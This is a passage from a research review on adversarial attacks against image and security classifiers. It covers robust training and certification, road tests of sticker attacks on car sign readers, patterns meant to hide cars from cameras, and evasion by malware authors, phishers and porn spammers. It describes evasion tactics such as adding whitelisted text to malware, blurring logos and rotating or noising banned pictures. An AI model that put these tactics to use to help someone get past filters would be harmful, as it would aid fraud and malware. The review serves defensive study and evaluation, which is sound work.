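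Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per round as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. It also needs a lot of data. After a while, robust accuracy on new images starts to fall even though the loss on the training images is still going down. The most effective remedy so far is to train on artificial images from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compiles results for CIFAR-10. A WideResNet trained without generated images reached 55.27% robust accuracy, while a similar one reached 63.35% with a million generated images and 67.31% with 20 million.

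### Whether scale will solve it

The fullest study of how far this can go is Bartoldson and colleagues' from 2024. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and varied the quality of the images as well. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For images of perfect quality, it is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

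where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E stays, however much anyone spends.

The formula showed that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their data. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder scored about one point higher with the same computation. The study's best network, trained on 500 million images, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, up from the previous best robust accuracy of 71%.

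Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited images of perfect quality. That is also roughly their estimate of human performance. Reaching it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which they estimate as 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Their best network took a little over 10^21, about a billionth as much.

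The exact figure of 10^30 is very uncertain, because it extends a curve a billion times beyond the data and assumes today's training method and a single family of networks. Huang and colleagues reached 72.03% by training a vision transformer on 50 million generated images to imitate the internal features of the image generator. A large WideResNet trained on the same number of images had reached 70.69%. Better methods can evidently improve on the curve, but a gain of one or two points is small compared with the gap that remains. The safest conclusion seems to be that scaling up the present method will not solve the problem at any realistic cost.

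### What people see in the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the test itself caused part of the remaining error. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without any attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, labelled the attacked versions of these images. The three people then labelled the originals too.

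All three did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions. The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, 28% of those the team checked and 7% of the whole test set. Some showed nothing recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers saw the same wrong object as the network.

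The more familiar figure of about 10% is people's estimated error rate on the whole attacked test set. It assumes that they would label the other 7,371 images correctly, which would give them an average accuracy of 90.46%. People also mislabelled some of the original photographs, so some of the errors are due to the images being tiny and blurry.

The study used only three testers, all from the team that built the network, so a larger one could easily change these numbers. The main observation is still convincing because anyone can check it by looking at the pictures. An attack within 8/255 produces faint static when the network is undefended, but to fool a very robust network it has to change what the picture seems to show, and sometimes it does. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. A score of 100% on this test is therefore the wrong target,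 but people still do much better than any network.

### The best figures so far

The highest scores on the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026 came from MeanSparse, a method applied after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports these scores and notes that the leaderboard has no network newer than 2024. The table's last column gives the share of correctly classified images that the attack turned into errors.

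| Test and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet | 94.8% | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | First standard adversarial training, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best network of the scaling study, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Transformer with generator features, 2026 | 95.1% | 72.0% | 24% |
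| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 21% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt with generator features, 2026 | 76.3% | 56.4% | 26% |

The 2017 figure comes from a 20-step attack, and AutoAttack would probably lower it a little. There is also some doubt about which CIFAR-10 network is best. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on the same leaderboard, ahead of MeanSparse, possibly because a stronger attack has since lowered the MeanSparse score.

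A decade of work has cut the success rate of a white-box attacker on CIFAR-10 from 100% to about 20%. This helps less against an attacker who can choose her image. If one image in five is vulnerable and she has ten to pick from, the chance that at least one works is about 89%.

These figures also apply only to the kind of change that the test allows. Huang and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt against attacks that limited the change to each pixel value, and it kept 56.4% accuracy when tested under that limit. When the test instead limited the overall length of the change to 2.0, it kept 47.6%. A change of that length averages only about 1.3/255 per pixel value, but the attacker may concentrate it in a few places. Talluri's review reports a much worse result from Dai and colleagues, who tested sixteen networks against nine kinds of attack at twenty strengths. Under the worst combination, the networks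 did worse than random guessing.

### The price in clean accuracy

Robust networks tend to make more mistakes on ordinary images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that this can be unavoidable, using an artificial task in which the reason is easy to see.

Suppose each input is either a cat or a dog. It has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which points to the right class 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 faint features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.03 for dogs and −0.03 for cats. A single faint feature predicts the class barely better than chance, but the average of all 10,000 predicts it correctly 99.9% of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the faint features, even when the strong one disagrees with them.

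An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can't do much to the strong one, but she can shift all of a cat's faint features from −0.03 to +0.03 on average, which makes them exactly like a dog's. The altered cat then looks just like an unaltered dog whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A classifier can't tell the two apart, so it must misclassify either the attacked cats or those unusual dogs.

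If the strong feature is right with probability p, and the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is δ, this reasoning gives

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 0.95, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

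The argument depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong. If it were always right, a classifier could ignore the faint features without losing accuracy. People label most photographs correctly from what they can see, so photographs may contain enough strong features for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. In that case, the theorem doesn't explain why robust networks lose accuracy in practice, and the loss comes from training methods that don't make full use of those features.

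Papers on robustness usually report a network's clean accuracy but not what an ordinary network would have scored. Bunzel compared each of 186 robust networks from RobustBench with several ordinary networks, including the best on record and, where available, one of exactly the same design. Only 90 had such a match. The last column of the table uses those 90, and the other columns use all 186.

| Test and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Points below the best ordinary network | Points below the same design |
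|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten. Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary one exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, since the ordinary network may be much larger or trained on far more data. Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, and on CIFAR-10 the error rate on ordinary images then rises from about 4% to about 12%. This comparison may slightly understate the loss on ImageNet, because Bunzel took the ordinary networks' scores from the original training recipes, and better recipes now exist.

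Robust networks now lose less accuracy on unaltered images than they used to. On ImageNet, the robust networks published in 2019 were on average 25 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network of that year, and those from 2024 were 14 points less accurate. The most robust networks are also among the more accurate of the robust networks. On CIFAR-10, the ten with the highest robust accuracy were about six points below the best ordinary network, half the average gap for the whole group. A trade-off fixed by the data would not shrink in this way, so at least part of the loss was due to poor training. Whether the remaining loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur.

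### Certificates from random noise

A certified defence can prove that a network is robust for one input at a time, which testing with attacks can't do. The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on them, and uses the most common label.

The guarantee comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and suppose that the winning class gets a share p of the votes, where p is more than half. Then no change to the image shorter than

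$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result of the vote. Φ is the same function as in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and the proof uses similar geometry. Changing the image by a length r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The winning class loses votes fastest if its boundary is flat and directly faces the shift. Even then its share is still Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which doesn't fall to one half until r reaches R.

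Suppose σ is 0.25 and 99% of the noisy copies get the label "dog". Then R is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The standard test allows every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 8/255, which gives a change of length 1.74, so R is only a third of that length. A change of length 0.58 spread evenly over the same image alters each value by 2.7/255. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it alters each value by 0.4/255, which is less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

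Adding more votes extends the radius only slowly. The defender has to estimate p from a sample. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, she can be 99.9% sure that p is above 0.99993, which extends the radius to 0.95. Classifying a single picture this way takes 100,000 runs of the network. More noise would also extend the radius, but it makes the copies harder to recognise. With σ at 0.25, the noise in a CIFAR-10 image is already about 24 times as long as the change of 0.58 in the example.

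Brau and colleagues describe a kind of certificate that takes much less computation, because it needs only one run of the network. It requires a network built so that its scores can't change faster than a known rate L as the image changes. If the winning class leads by a margin M, no change to the image smaller than a radius of M/(L√2) can alter the label. For example, a lead of 0.5 with L = 1 gives a radius of 0.35. The method doesn't work for ordinary networks, because the estimates of L that are practical to compute are so large that the radius is close to zero. The attention layers in transformers have no limit on how fast their outputs can change, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

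A certificate of either kind guarantees that the label is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that confidently mistakes a dog for a cat can get a large certificate for "cat". An image that an attacker has already pushed well across the boundary can get one too, so a certificate on an incoming picture doesn't prove that nobody has tampered with it. The guarantee also doesn't cover longer changes, or changes such as a rotation that may be hard to notice but alter almost every pixel. With smoothing, there is also a small chance, 0.1% in the example above, that the certificate is wrong. The software can be wrong too. According to Talluri, He and colleagues found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

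Within those limits, the share of test images that are correctly classified and have a large enough certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while the score after an attack is only an upper bound. But certified networks either take longer to classify each image or, as Huang and colleagues note, do worse against real attacks than adversarially trained ones. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to work at scale.

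### Robustness to random changes

Some researchers aim for less. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a classifier still gives the right answer after a random change to the image:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big],$$

where δ comes from some chosen distribution, such as uniform noise within the budget. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared thirteen training methods by this measure, using 229 networks and seven collections of images. The table shows three versions of one small network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The noise changes each value by at most 0.03, or about 8/255, and the third column counts only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

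| Training | Clean accuracy | Still correct under random noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The ordinary network almost always withstands random noise but never withstands AutoAttack, although both stay within roughly the same budget. If one change in a billion causes an error, the classifier has a probabilistic robustness of 99.9999999%, and random noise would almost never reveal the problem. But an attacker can follow the gradient instead of choosing changes at random, and may find an error within a few steps.

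The weaker goal makes sense when nobody is attacking, as with a noisy camera sensor. Training with random noise is then the better choice, because it lowers clean accuracy by less than one point here, compared with eleven for adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues argue that there may be little need for special methods to improve probabilistic robustness, because adversarial training already improves it, but they acknowledge that the special methods reduce clean accuracy less.

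The same experiments include another example of a misleading test. One of the special methods trains the network on the worst of many random changes, rather than on deliberate attacks. The resulting network seemed fairly robust, keeping 33.45% accuracy under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. But when Zhang and colleagues ran 20 steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss, its accuracy was zero.

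## Tests of attacks on commercial and physical systems

The scores and certificates above apply to an attacker who starts from a photograph someone else chose and may change it only slightly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* argues that people who attack real products are rarely in that position. In 2018 its five authors looked for a product or service where an attacker would need to make a change nobody could notice, and found no convincing example.

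### Attackers with easier options

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The picture must still show the fight, but the viewers want the stream to succeed, so they will tolerate odd cropping or a wide border. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition has even more freedom, because he can show the camera anything.

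Researchers' most common example is a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misses it. According to the paper, a vandal could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Neither takes any knowledge of machine learning, and the car will miss a sign lying on the ground in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway. Similarly, a driver who makes software misread her licence plate may still be caught when a person reviews the photograph, so fake mud or a retractable cover would work better.

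In the simplest attack, which the paper calls the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this easier whenever it lowers accuracy on unmodified images. At the error rates Bunzel found for ordinary and robust CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, the attacker would need an average of 25 tries against the ordinary network and about 8 against the robust one.

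Goodfellow, one of the five authors, defends the study of small changes as basic research. In 2014 he and his colleagues meant them as a toy problem that would be easy to score. Nobody can automatically check a model's answers on arbitrary images, because most have no label. But a small enough change leaves the label valid, so every labelled photograph supplies a huge number of new test images with known answers. A model that gets them wrong has learned something other than the intended concept, whether or not a criminal would use such an image.

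Goodfellow and his colleagues hoped that a solution to the toy problem of small changes would carry over to other kinds of change, but so far it mostly hasn't. The 2018 paper tested this on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its perturbation budget. An attack that altered only the background, leaving the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, reduced the network's accuracy to zero. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

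### From printed pictures to road signs

In the first physical attacks, described in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered ImageNet photographs, photographed the printouts with a phone, and fed the new photographs to an image-classification network. When they used a one-step attack with a budget of 16/255, the network mislabelled about two thirds of the photographs. Attacks with many small steps fooled it less often, probably because printing and photographing destroy the subtler patterns that such attacks produce. The researchers had the network's parameters and photographed flat sheets of paper, both of which made the attack easier.

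*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier. The attack used printed speed-limit signs, designed without access to the car's model, that consistently fooled the car in real driving.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on cars in general. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from best-selling US brands and reproduced three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to hide a sign from the car. All three attacks had already fooled research models other than the ones used to design them. Wang and colleagues computed each set of stickers on two public object detectors, as a transfer attacker would.

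One of the cars detects only stop signs, two detect only speed limit signs, and one detects both, giving five pairs of car and sign. The team tested each pair with three attacks and two substitute models, for a total of 30 combinations. For each combination, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

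In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed on every run. In the other two it succeeded on every run.

| Attack | Average transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attacks' laboratory ranking did not predict which would work. FTE had by far the best record and had even fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test. Both successes were against the stop-sign reader of the same car, and all six attacks failed against that car's speed-limit reader.

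Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems too high, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues think that much of the gap comes from the cars' memory of signs. They showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Covering a sign makes no difference once such a car has recognised it, so a hiding attack has to work whenever the car might recognise the sign.

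Suppose that a car gets m separate chances to recognise a sign, and that an attack succeeds at each with probability x. If the chances are independent, then

$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1-(1-x)^m.$$

If an attack succeeds on half of individual video frames (x = 0.5) and the car processes five frames (m = 5), hiding a sign works 3% of the time, because the attack must succeed on every frame. Making the car detect a nonexistent sign works 97% of the time, because the attack only has to succeed on one frame. Earlier papers averaged success over frames, so they would have reported 50% for both attacks.

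The researchers applied a version of this formula to new measurements of the three attacks, this time giving the attacker full access to the model. RP2 hid a stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its average success rate was 56.8%, but its estimated success rate against a car with a memory was 6.6%. The corresponding rates were 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE, and 87.1% and 45.1% for SIB.

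In transfer attacks on six other research models, SIB had an estimated success rate of 12.4% at hiding a sign, while its method for producing a fake sign reached 64.2%. The road test covered only hiding, so its low success rate does not show that fake signs would also rarely work.

Memory can't explain all the failures, though. One of the four cars showed no such memory, yet all six attacks on it failed. The only car that any attack fooled did have such a memory. Many of the failures may have happened simply because the carmakers' models differ too much from the public detectors for the stickers to transfer.

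The slow driving may also have made the attacks look weaker than they are. The runs started from roughly 50 metres away, a distance a car covers in about 22 seconds at 5 mph and less than four at 30 mph. If memory matters as much as Wang and colleagues believe, the cars in the test had several times as many chances to recognise each sign as they would have in traffic.

### A pattern to hide a car from a camera

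People who want to hide their own cars from surveillance cameras can cover a much larger area than a few patches on a sign. Bill Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City, started the noRecognition project to let people opt out of automated tracking. His software generates a pattern, tests whether a detector still recognises a person or vehicle with that pattern on it, and adjusts the pattern if it does. By August 2026 he had run about 31 million of these tests, according to TechSpot, and reported patterns that evaded all 11 of the open-source detection programs he tried.

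That doesn't mean one pattern beats all 11. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he had solved the problem of beating any single model but was still looking for a pattern that works on many at once (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026). Someone walking down a street needs that kind of pattern because she doesn't know which software each camera runs.

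The most detailed figures are the project's own, reported on a hobbyist's blog in hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026). In simulation, patterned clothing that covered the whole garment area hid its wearer from a detector the project had extracted from a commercial camera in 148 of 240 trials (61.7%). The project also tests a plain black garment of the same size, because covering part of a body can confuse a detector without any special pattern. This is a sensible control, but nobody outside the project has confirmed the results.

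Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a licence-plate camera made by Flock Safety. The video came out a few weeks after Swearingen said at the Def Con security conference in August, "We proved it was effective." Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes a much narrower success. The camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence, and Swearingen says it saves no photograph when confidence is below 75%. It still detected the car with the bodywork wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera missed the car only after the team had also wrapped the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

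A plain wrap over the windows might have had the same effect. Without a control like the black garment, the test can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the glass. People can also spot a car in a loud geometric wrap very easily. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, likewise reports "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) raises the concern that such clothing is "mostly security theater", and says there is no reason to trust it without serious testing. The Yaris test supports this, since 31 million tests on a computer did not predict the result with one real camera.

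### A malware scanner and a spam filter

Attacks on files and emails avoid the problems that paint, distance and light can cause, because the attacker controls exactly what reaches the classifier. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes two attacks of this kind on security products.

Cylance sold an antivirus program that combined a machine learning detector with a whitelist, which recognised certain harmless software to prevent false alarms. Outside researchers worked out the contents of the whitelist from the program itself. They then added text matching the whitelist to malicious files, and the scanner rated those files as harmless. The researchers had rediscovered Lowd and Meek's good-word attack, which targeted spam filters more than a decade earlier.

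The other product was Proofpoint's spam filter, which adds metadata to the emails it processes. Researchers used this metadata to build a copy of the filter. They then designed emails that got past the copy, and the same emails got past the real filter.

Raff and colleagues consider the Proofpoint attack low-risk because it beat only one part of the company's detection system. That may well be right, and it fits Apruzzese and colleagues' point that a model is only one component of a product. But Raff and colleagues cite Proofpoint's own response to the disclosure, and the company has an interest in describing the rest of its system as sound.

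### What a query count leaves out

In 2021 several technology companies held a contest in which teams altered phishing web pages to get them past machine learning detectors. Four teams beat all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

Apruzzese and colleagues use the contest to show how much time and expert knowledge go into an attack that needs few queries. A query count starts when the attacker submits the first page, so it excludes the hours spent reading the page's code, guessing which features a detector uses, and testing changes on the attacker's own detectors.

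Suppose, using invented figures, that one team studies the problem for 40 hours and then needs 320 queries, while another spends two hours writing a script that makes 9,982. The first team makes far fewer queries but uses 20 times as much skilled labour. A criminal who pays for labour and gets queries almost free would prefer the script. If the detector's owner blocks anyone who submits more than a few hundred pages, only the first team's method works. That team can probably also reuse much of what it learned for the next page.

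The same caution applies to the query counts for the Square Attack and other automatic methods. Those counts reflect nearly all the effort of attacking one image, because the software already exists and works on any image. They don't include the effort of adapting the software to something like a web page, which has to keep working and look right after every change.

### Eight cases and six reasons to discount them

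Raff and colleagues reviewed eight incidents that other people had presented as real-world attacks on machine learning. Most came from ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE. They give six reasons why such a case may be weaker evidence of danger than it seems:

1. The attacker had an easier way to get the same result.
2. The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants.
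3. Ordinary measures outside machine learning would largely prevent it.
4. The attack took place in a laboratory, on tidy data and without the rest of the system.
5. Academics attacked a realistic or even a live system, but it isn't clear who else would want to.
6. Outsiders found the weakness and told the company, and nobody has confirmed that criminals used it.

| Case | Reasons for discounting it | Response they recommend |
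|---|---|---|
| Text added to malware to fool Cylance | Found by outsiders | A robust model |
| Leak of a face recognition company's code and training data | Found by outsiders | Safer data storage, then a robust model |
| Copy of Proofpoint's spam filter | Goal not achieved; found by outsiders | None |
| Printed patch on a hat, to avoid face recognition | Laboratory only; goal not achieved; easier way | Crop out the patch, or have a person check |
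| Sound that makes a voice check accept an impostor | Laboratory only; ordinary measures; goal not achieved | Accept calls only from registered devices |
| Copy of a machine translation model | Laboratory only; no clear attacker; goal not achieved | None |
| Faked faces used to defraud a Chinese tax office | Ordinary measures | Fingerprints, or registration in person |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | None | None |

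The reasons are most persuasive in the case of the hat. Its patch worked much less well on face recognition models it wasn't made for. The patch is also a conspicuous sticker on the forehead, so a guard who sees it may look more closely at a wearer who wants to avoid attention. The pattern on the Yaris could draw attention in the same way.

Some of the other reasons are weaker grounds for dismissing a case. In the tax office fraud, criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a face check and took $77 million. Fingerprint checks might have prevented this, but that is an argument about the remedy, and the loss was real. Raff and colleagues themselves say that an attacker would have clear reasons and abilities to use the weaknesses that outsiders find and report. These cases lack only a confirmed crime. Raff and colleagues also discount the Proofpoint attack because it wouldn't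 achieve an attacker's goal, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

Only four of the eight cases involve adversarial examples as defined here: the two security products, the hat and the voice check. The others are theft, copying and impersonation. The review also left out incidents with no second source and those that relied only on human effort, though much of what criminals do to get past filters is crude manual work. The eight cases can therefore show what kind of product is exposed, but not how often attacks happen.

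### When a robust model is worth having

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should manage the risk in ways other than making the model robust, such as requiring customers to register, retraining the model regularly, or having people check a random sample of its decisions. Cylance is a useful test of their judgement because it is one of the two cases where they accept that the model must be robust.

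Most of those other measures fail for antivirus software, because it runs on the customer's own computer. An attacker can buy a copy, take it apart, and test as many files as she likes without the company seeing any queries. Registration wouldn't stop someone willing to pay for a copy, and retraining the detector would help only until she examined the next version. Once she has a list of text that the scanner trusts, she can paste it into any new file with almost no effort.

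Their judgement about Cylance seems right on balance, although their first reason for discounting the hat, that attackers have an easier way, might also discount the attack on Cylance. They point out elsewhere that malware authors can get past antivirus programs by "packing" a file, which scrambles its contents until it runs, and that this is easy and needs no knowledge of machine learning. But pasting in text, as the Cylance attack does, is about as easy as packing, whereas an effective hat takes more work than an ordinary disguise.

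Cylance needed a different kind of robustness from the kind that most of the scores above measure. Training against changes within a small budget wouldn't help, because the attacker can add as much text as she wants. The remedies for good-word attacks that Raff and colleagues cite include classifiers in which extra content can raise a file's malware score but never lower it, so the attacker gains nothing by adding text. But these classifiers can't count signs of harmlessness in a file's favour, so they are likely to raise more false alarms, which Cylance's whitelist was meant to prevent. They also do nothing about packing.

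Their argument about Cylance applies to more products than their title suggests. Phones, cars and cameras all contain models that a determined owner can extract, as noRecognition reportedly did with a camera's person detector. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning models did nothing to protect those models. Many of those apps probably have nothing worth attacking, but limiting queries to the company's servers does not protect the ones that do.

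Raff and colleagues also expect their advice to become outdated. As companies close off the easier routes, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option left. They therefore recommend that companies include robustness in their long-term plans, and that governments, banks and firms that supply models to other companies start assessing the risk now.

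## What attackers do to phishing, spam and image filters

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, so evidence about criminals has to come from the pages, posts and pictures that criminals sent through real filters. Two teams have searched large collections of these for adversarial examples. Both found many inputs that someone had apparently altered to get past a classifier, but neither could trace any of them to a gradient method.

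### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues studied the July 2022 logs of a commercial detector that examines screenshots of web pages. The detector uses several image classifiers, including one that identifies logos and another that finds boxes where a visitor would type. It combines their results into a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. It automatically blocks pages with clearly high scores, allows those with clearly low scores, and sends the rest to a human analyst.

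The detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages that month. It could not confidently classify 9,174 of the pages linked to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of these pages looking for possible adversarial examples, and stopped once they had found 100, after viewing about 4,600. The pages they rejected had been hard to classify simply because they were unlike the detector's training data. Some showed a company's new logo, for instance, or a background that changes often, like Netflix's.

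The figure of 100 is therefore where the researchers stopped, and not a total. If the other half of the pages were similar, there would be about 200 in all, or 2% of the uncertain cases. The 100 pages used these tactics:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
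| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Pattern in the background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Part of the page masked | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one tactic. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking make it harder for software to read the company's name, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. Six pages had neither a logo nor a name. A hurried visitor may not notice, but a detector that relies mainly on logos has no logo to check.

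Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that gradient methods produced these pages. Anyone could make the same changes in an image editor without knowing how the detector works. It is also hard for a phisher to get feedback from this detector, because she would have to subscribe to the company's security product, visit her own page, and wait to see whether it was blocklisted. Since simple tricks work, she has little reason to try anything harder.

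The researchers accept that they can't prove this argument, because it is about the attacker's motive. A blurred logo looks the same whether the phisher guessed how much blur to use or ran a program that tried a thousand settings. The researchers write that they could be certain only by asking the attacker.

Some of the 100 pages may not be attacks on a classifier. A phisher can blur a logo by accident, by copying a small one and enlarging it, and the reviewers asked only whether a page *could* be an adversarial example. Apruzzese and colleagues have published screenshots of all 100 pages, so others can judge.

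### Altered pictures on Chinese social media

The intention to evade a filter is clearer in pornographic advertising. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied pictures that spammers use to promote pornographic apps and websites, and also gambling and drugs. Chinese platforms ban such pictures, so spammers alter them enough to fool the filters while keeping the content recognisable to customers.

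Between March and August 2018, the team collected 4,042,698 images from Baidu Tieba, a large group of forums, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging site. On Tieba, their software kept returning to the newest posts so that it could save pictures before moderators deleted them. They then searched the collection with a tool of their own, Malèna, which works in four steps:

1. Keep only the images that contain text or a QR code, since an advertisement has to tell people how to reach the seller.
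2. Find each person in the image and cut out that region.
3. Run a pornography classifier on each region separately.
4. Run four existing detectors on the whole image, and count it only if at least one of them misses it.

The third step relies on the fact that spammers can't ruin the whole picture without losing customers. If one region is still recognisable, Malèna can catch it even when a detector would misclassify the picture as a whole.

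Malèna found 4,353 altered pictures among some four million images, or about one in 930. In a test on 500 hand-labelled images, half of them altered advertisements, it found 85% of the advertisements, and 91% of its flags were correct. The 91% doesn't apply to the full collection, where altered pictures are far rarer. Malèna wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 other images in the test, and at that rate it would have raised some 340,000 false alarms in the full collection. Either the test images were unusually difficult or someone removed the false alarms by hand.

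Spammers added noise to almost half of the altered pictures. In 35%, they covered part of the body, for example with a sticker. They rotated 25% and blurred 19%, and combined at least three kinds of alteration in 816 pictures. They also disguised the contact details. Of 1,430 QR codes, 595 failed to scan in a common program but still worked in WeChat, the messaging app customers would use.

The four detectors performed as follows on the 4,353 pictures:

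| Detector | Pictures caught | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 1,310 | 70% |
| Baidu's image checker | 1,546 | 64% |
| Yahoo's open-source model | 1,728 | 60% |
| Clarifai | 1,242 | 71% |

More than a third of the pictures (35.6%) got past all four detectors. The miss rates overstate how often the detectors fail, because the study left out every altered picture that all four caught.

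Yuan and colleagues also applied five of the alterations to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures and tested the results on Google's and Yahoo's detectors. Rotating a picture by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference, but diagonal rotations made it much harder to detect. A little noise worked about as well as a lot. Green pictures were the hardest to detect and red ones the easiest, probably because the detectors use skin colour. A spammer could find any of these effects with a few tries and then use it on every picture.

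The largest campaign in the study seems to have worked roughly this way. It used 1,325 altered pictures to advertise at least seven apps, and 1,238 of the pictures were versions of one original.

### The search for computed changes

Researchers usually study adversarial examples whose changes are almost invisible. Yuan and colleagues then inspected all the pictures they had found, and none with such changes had got past all four detectors.

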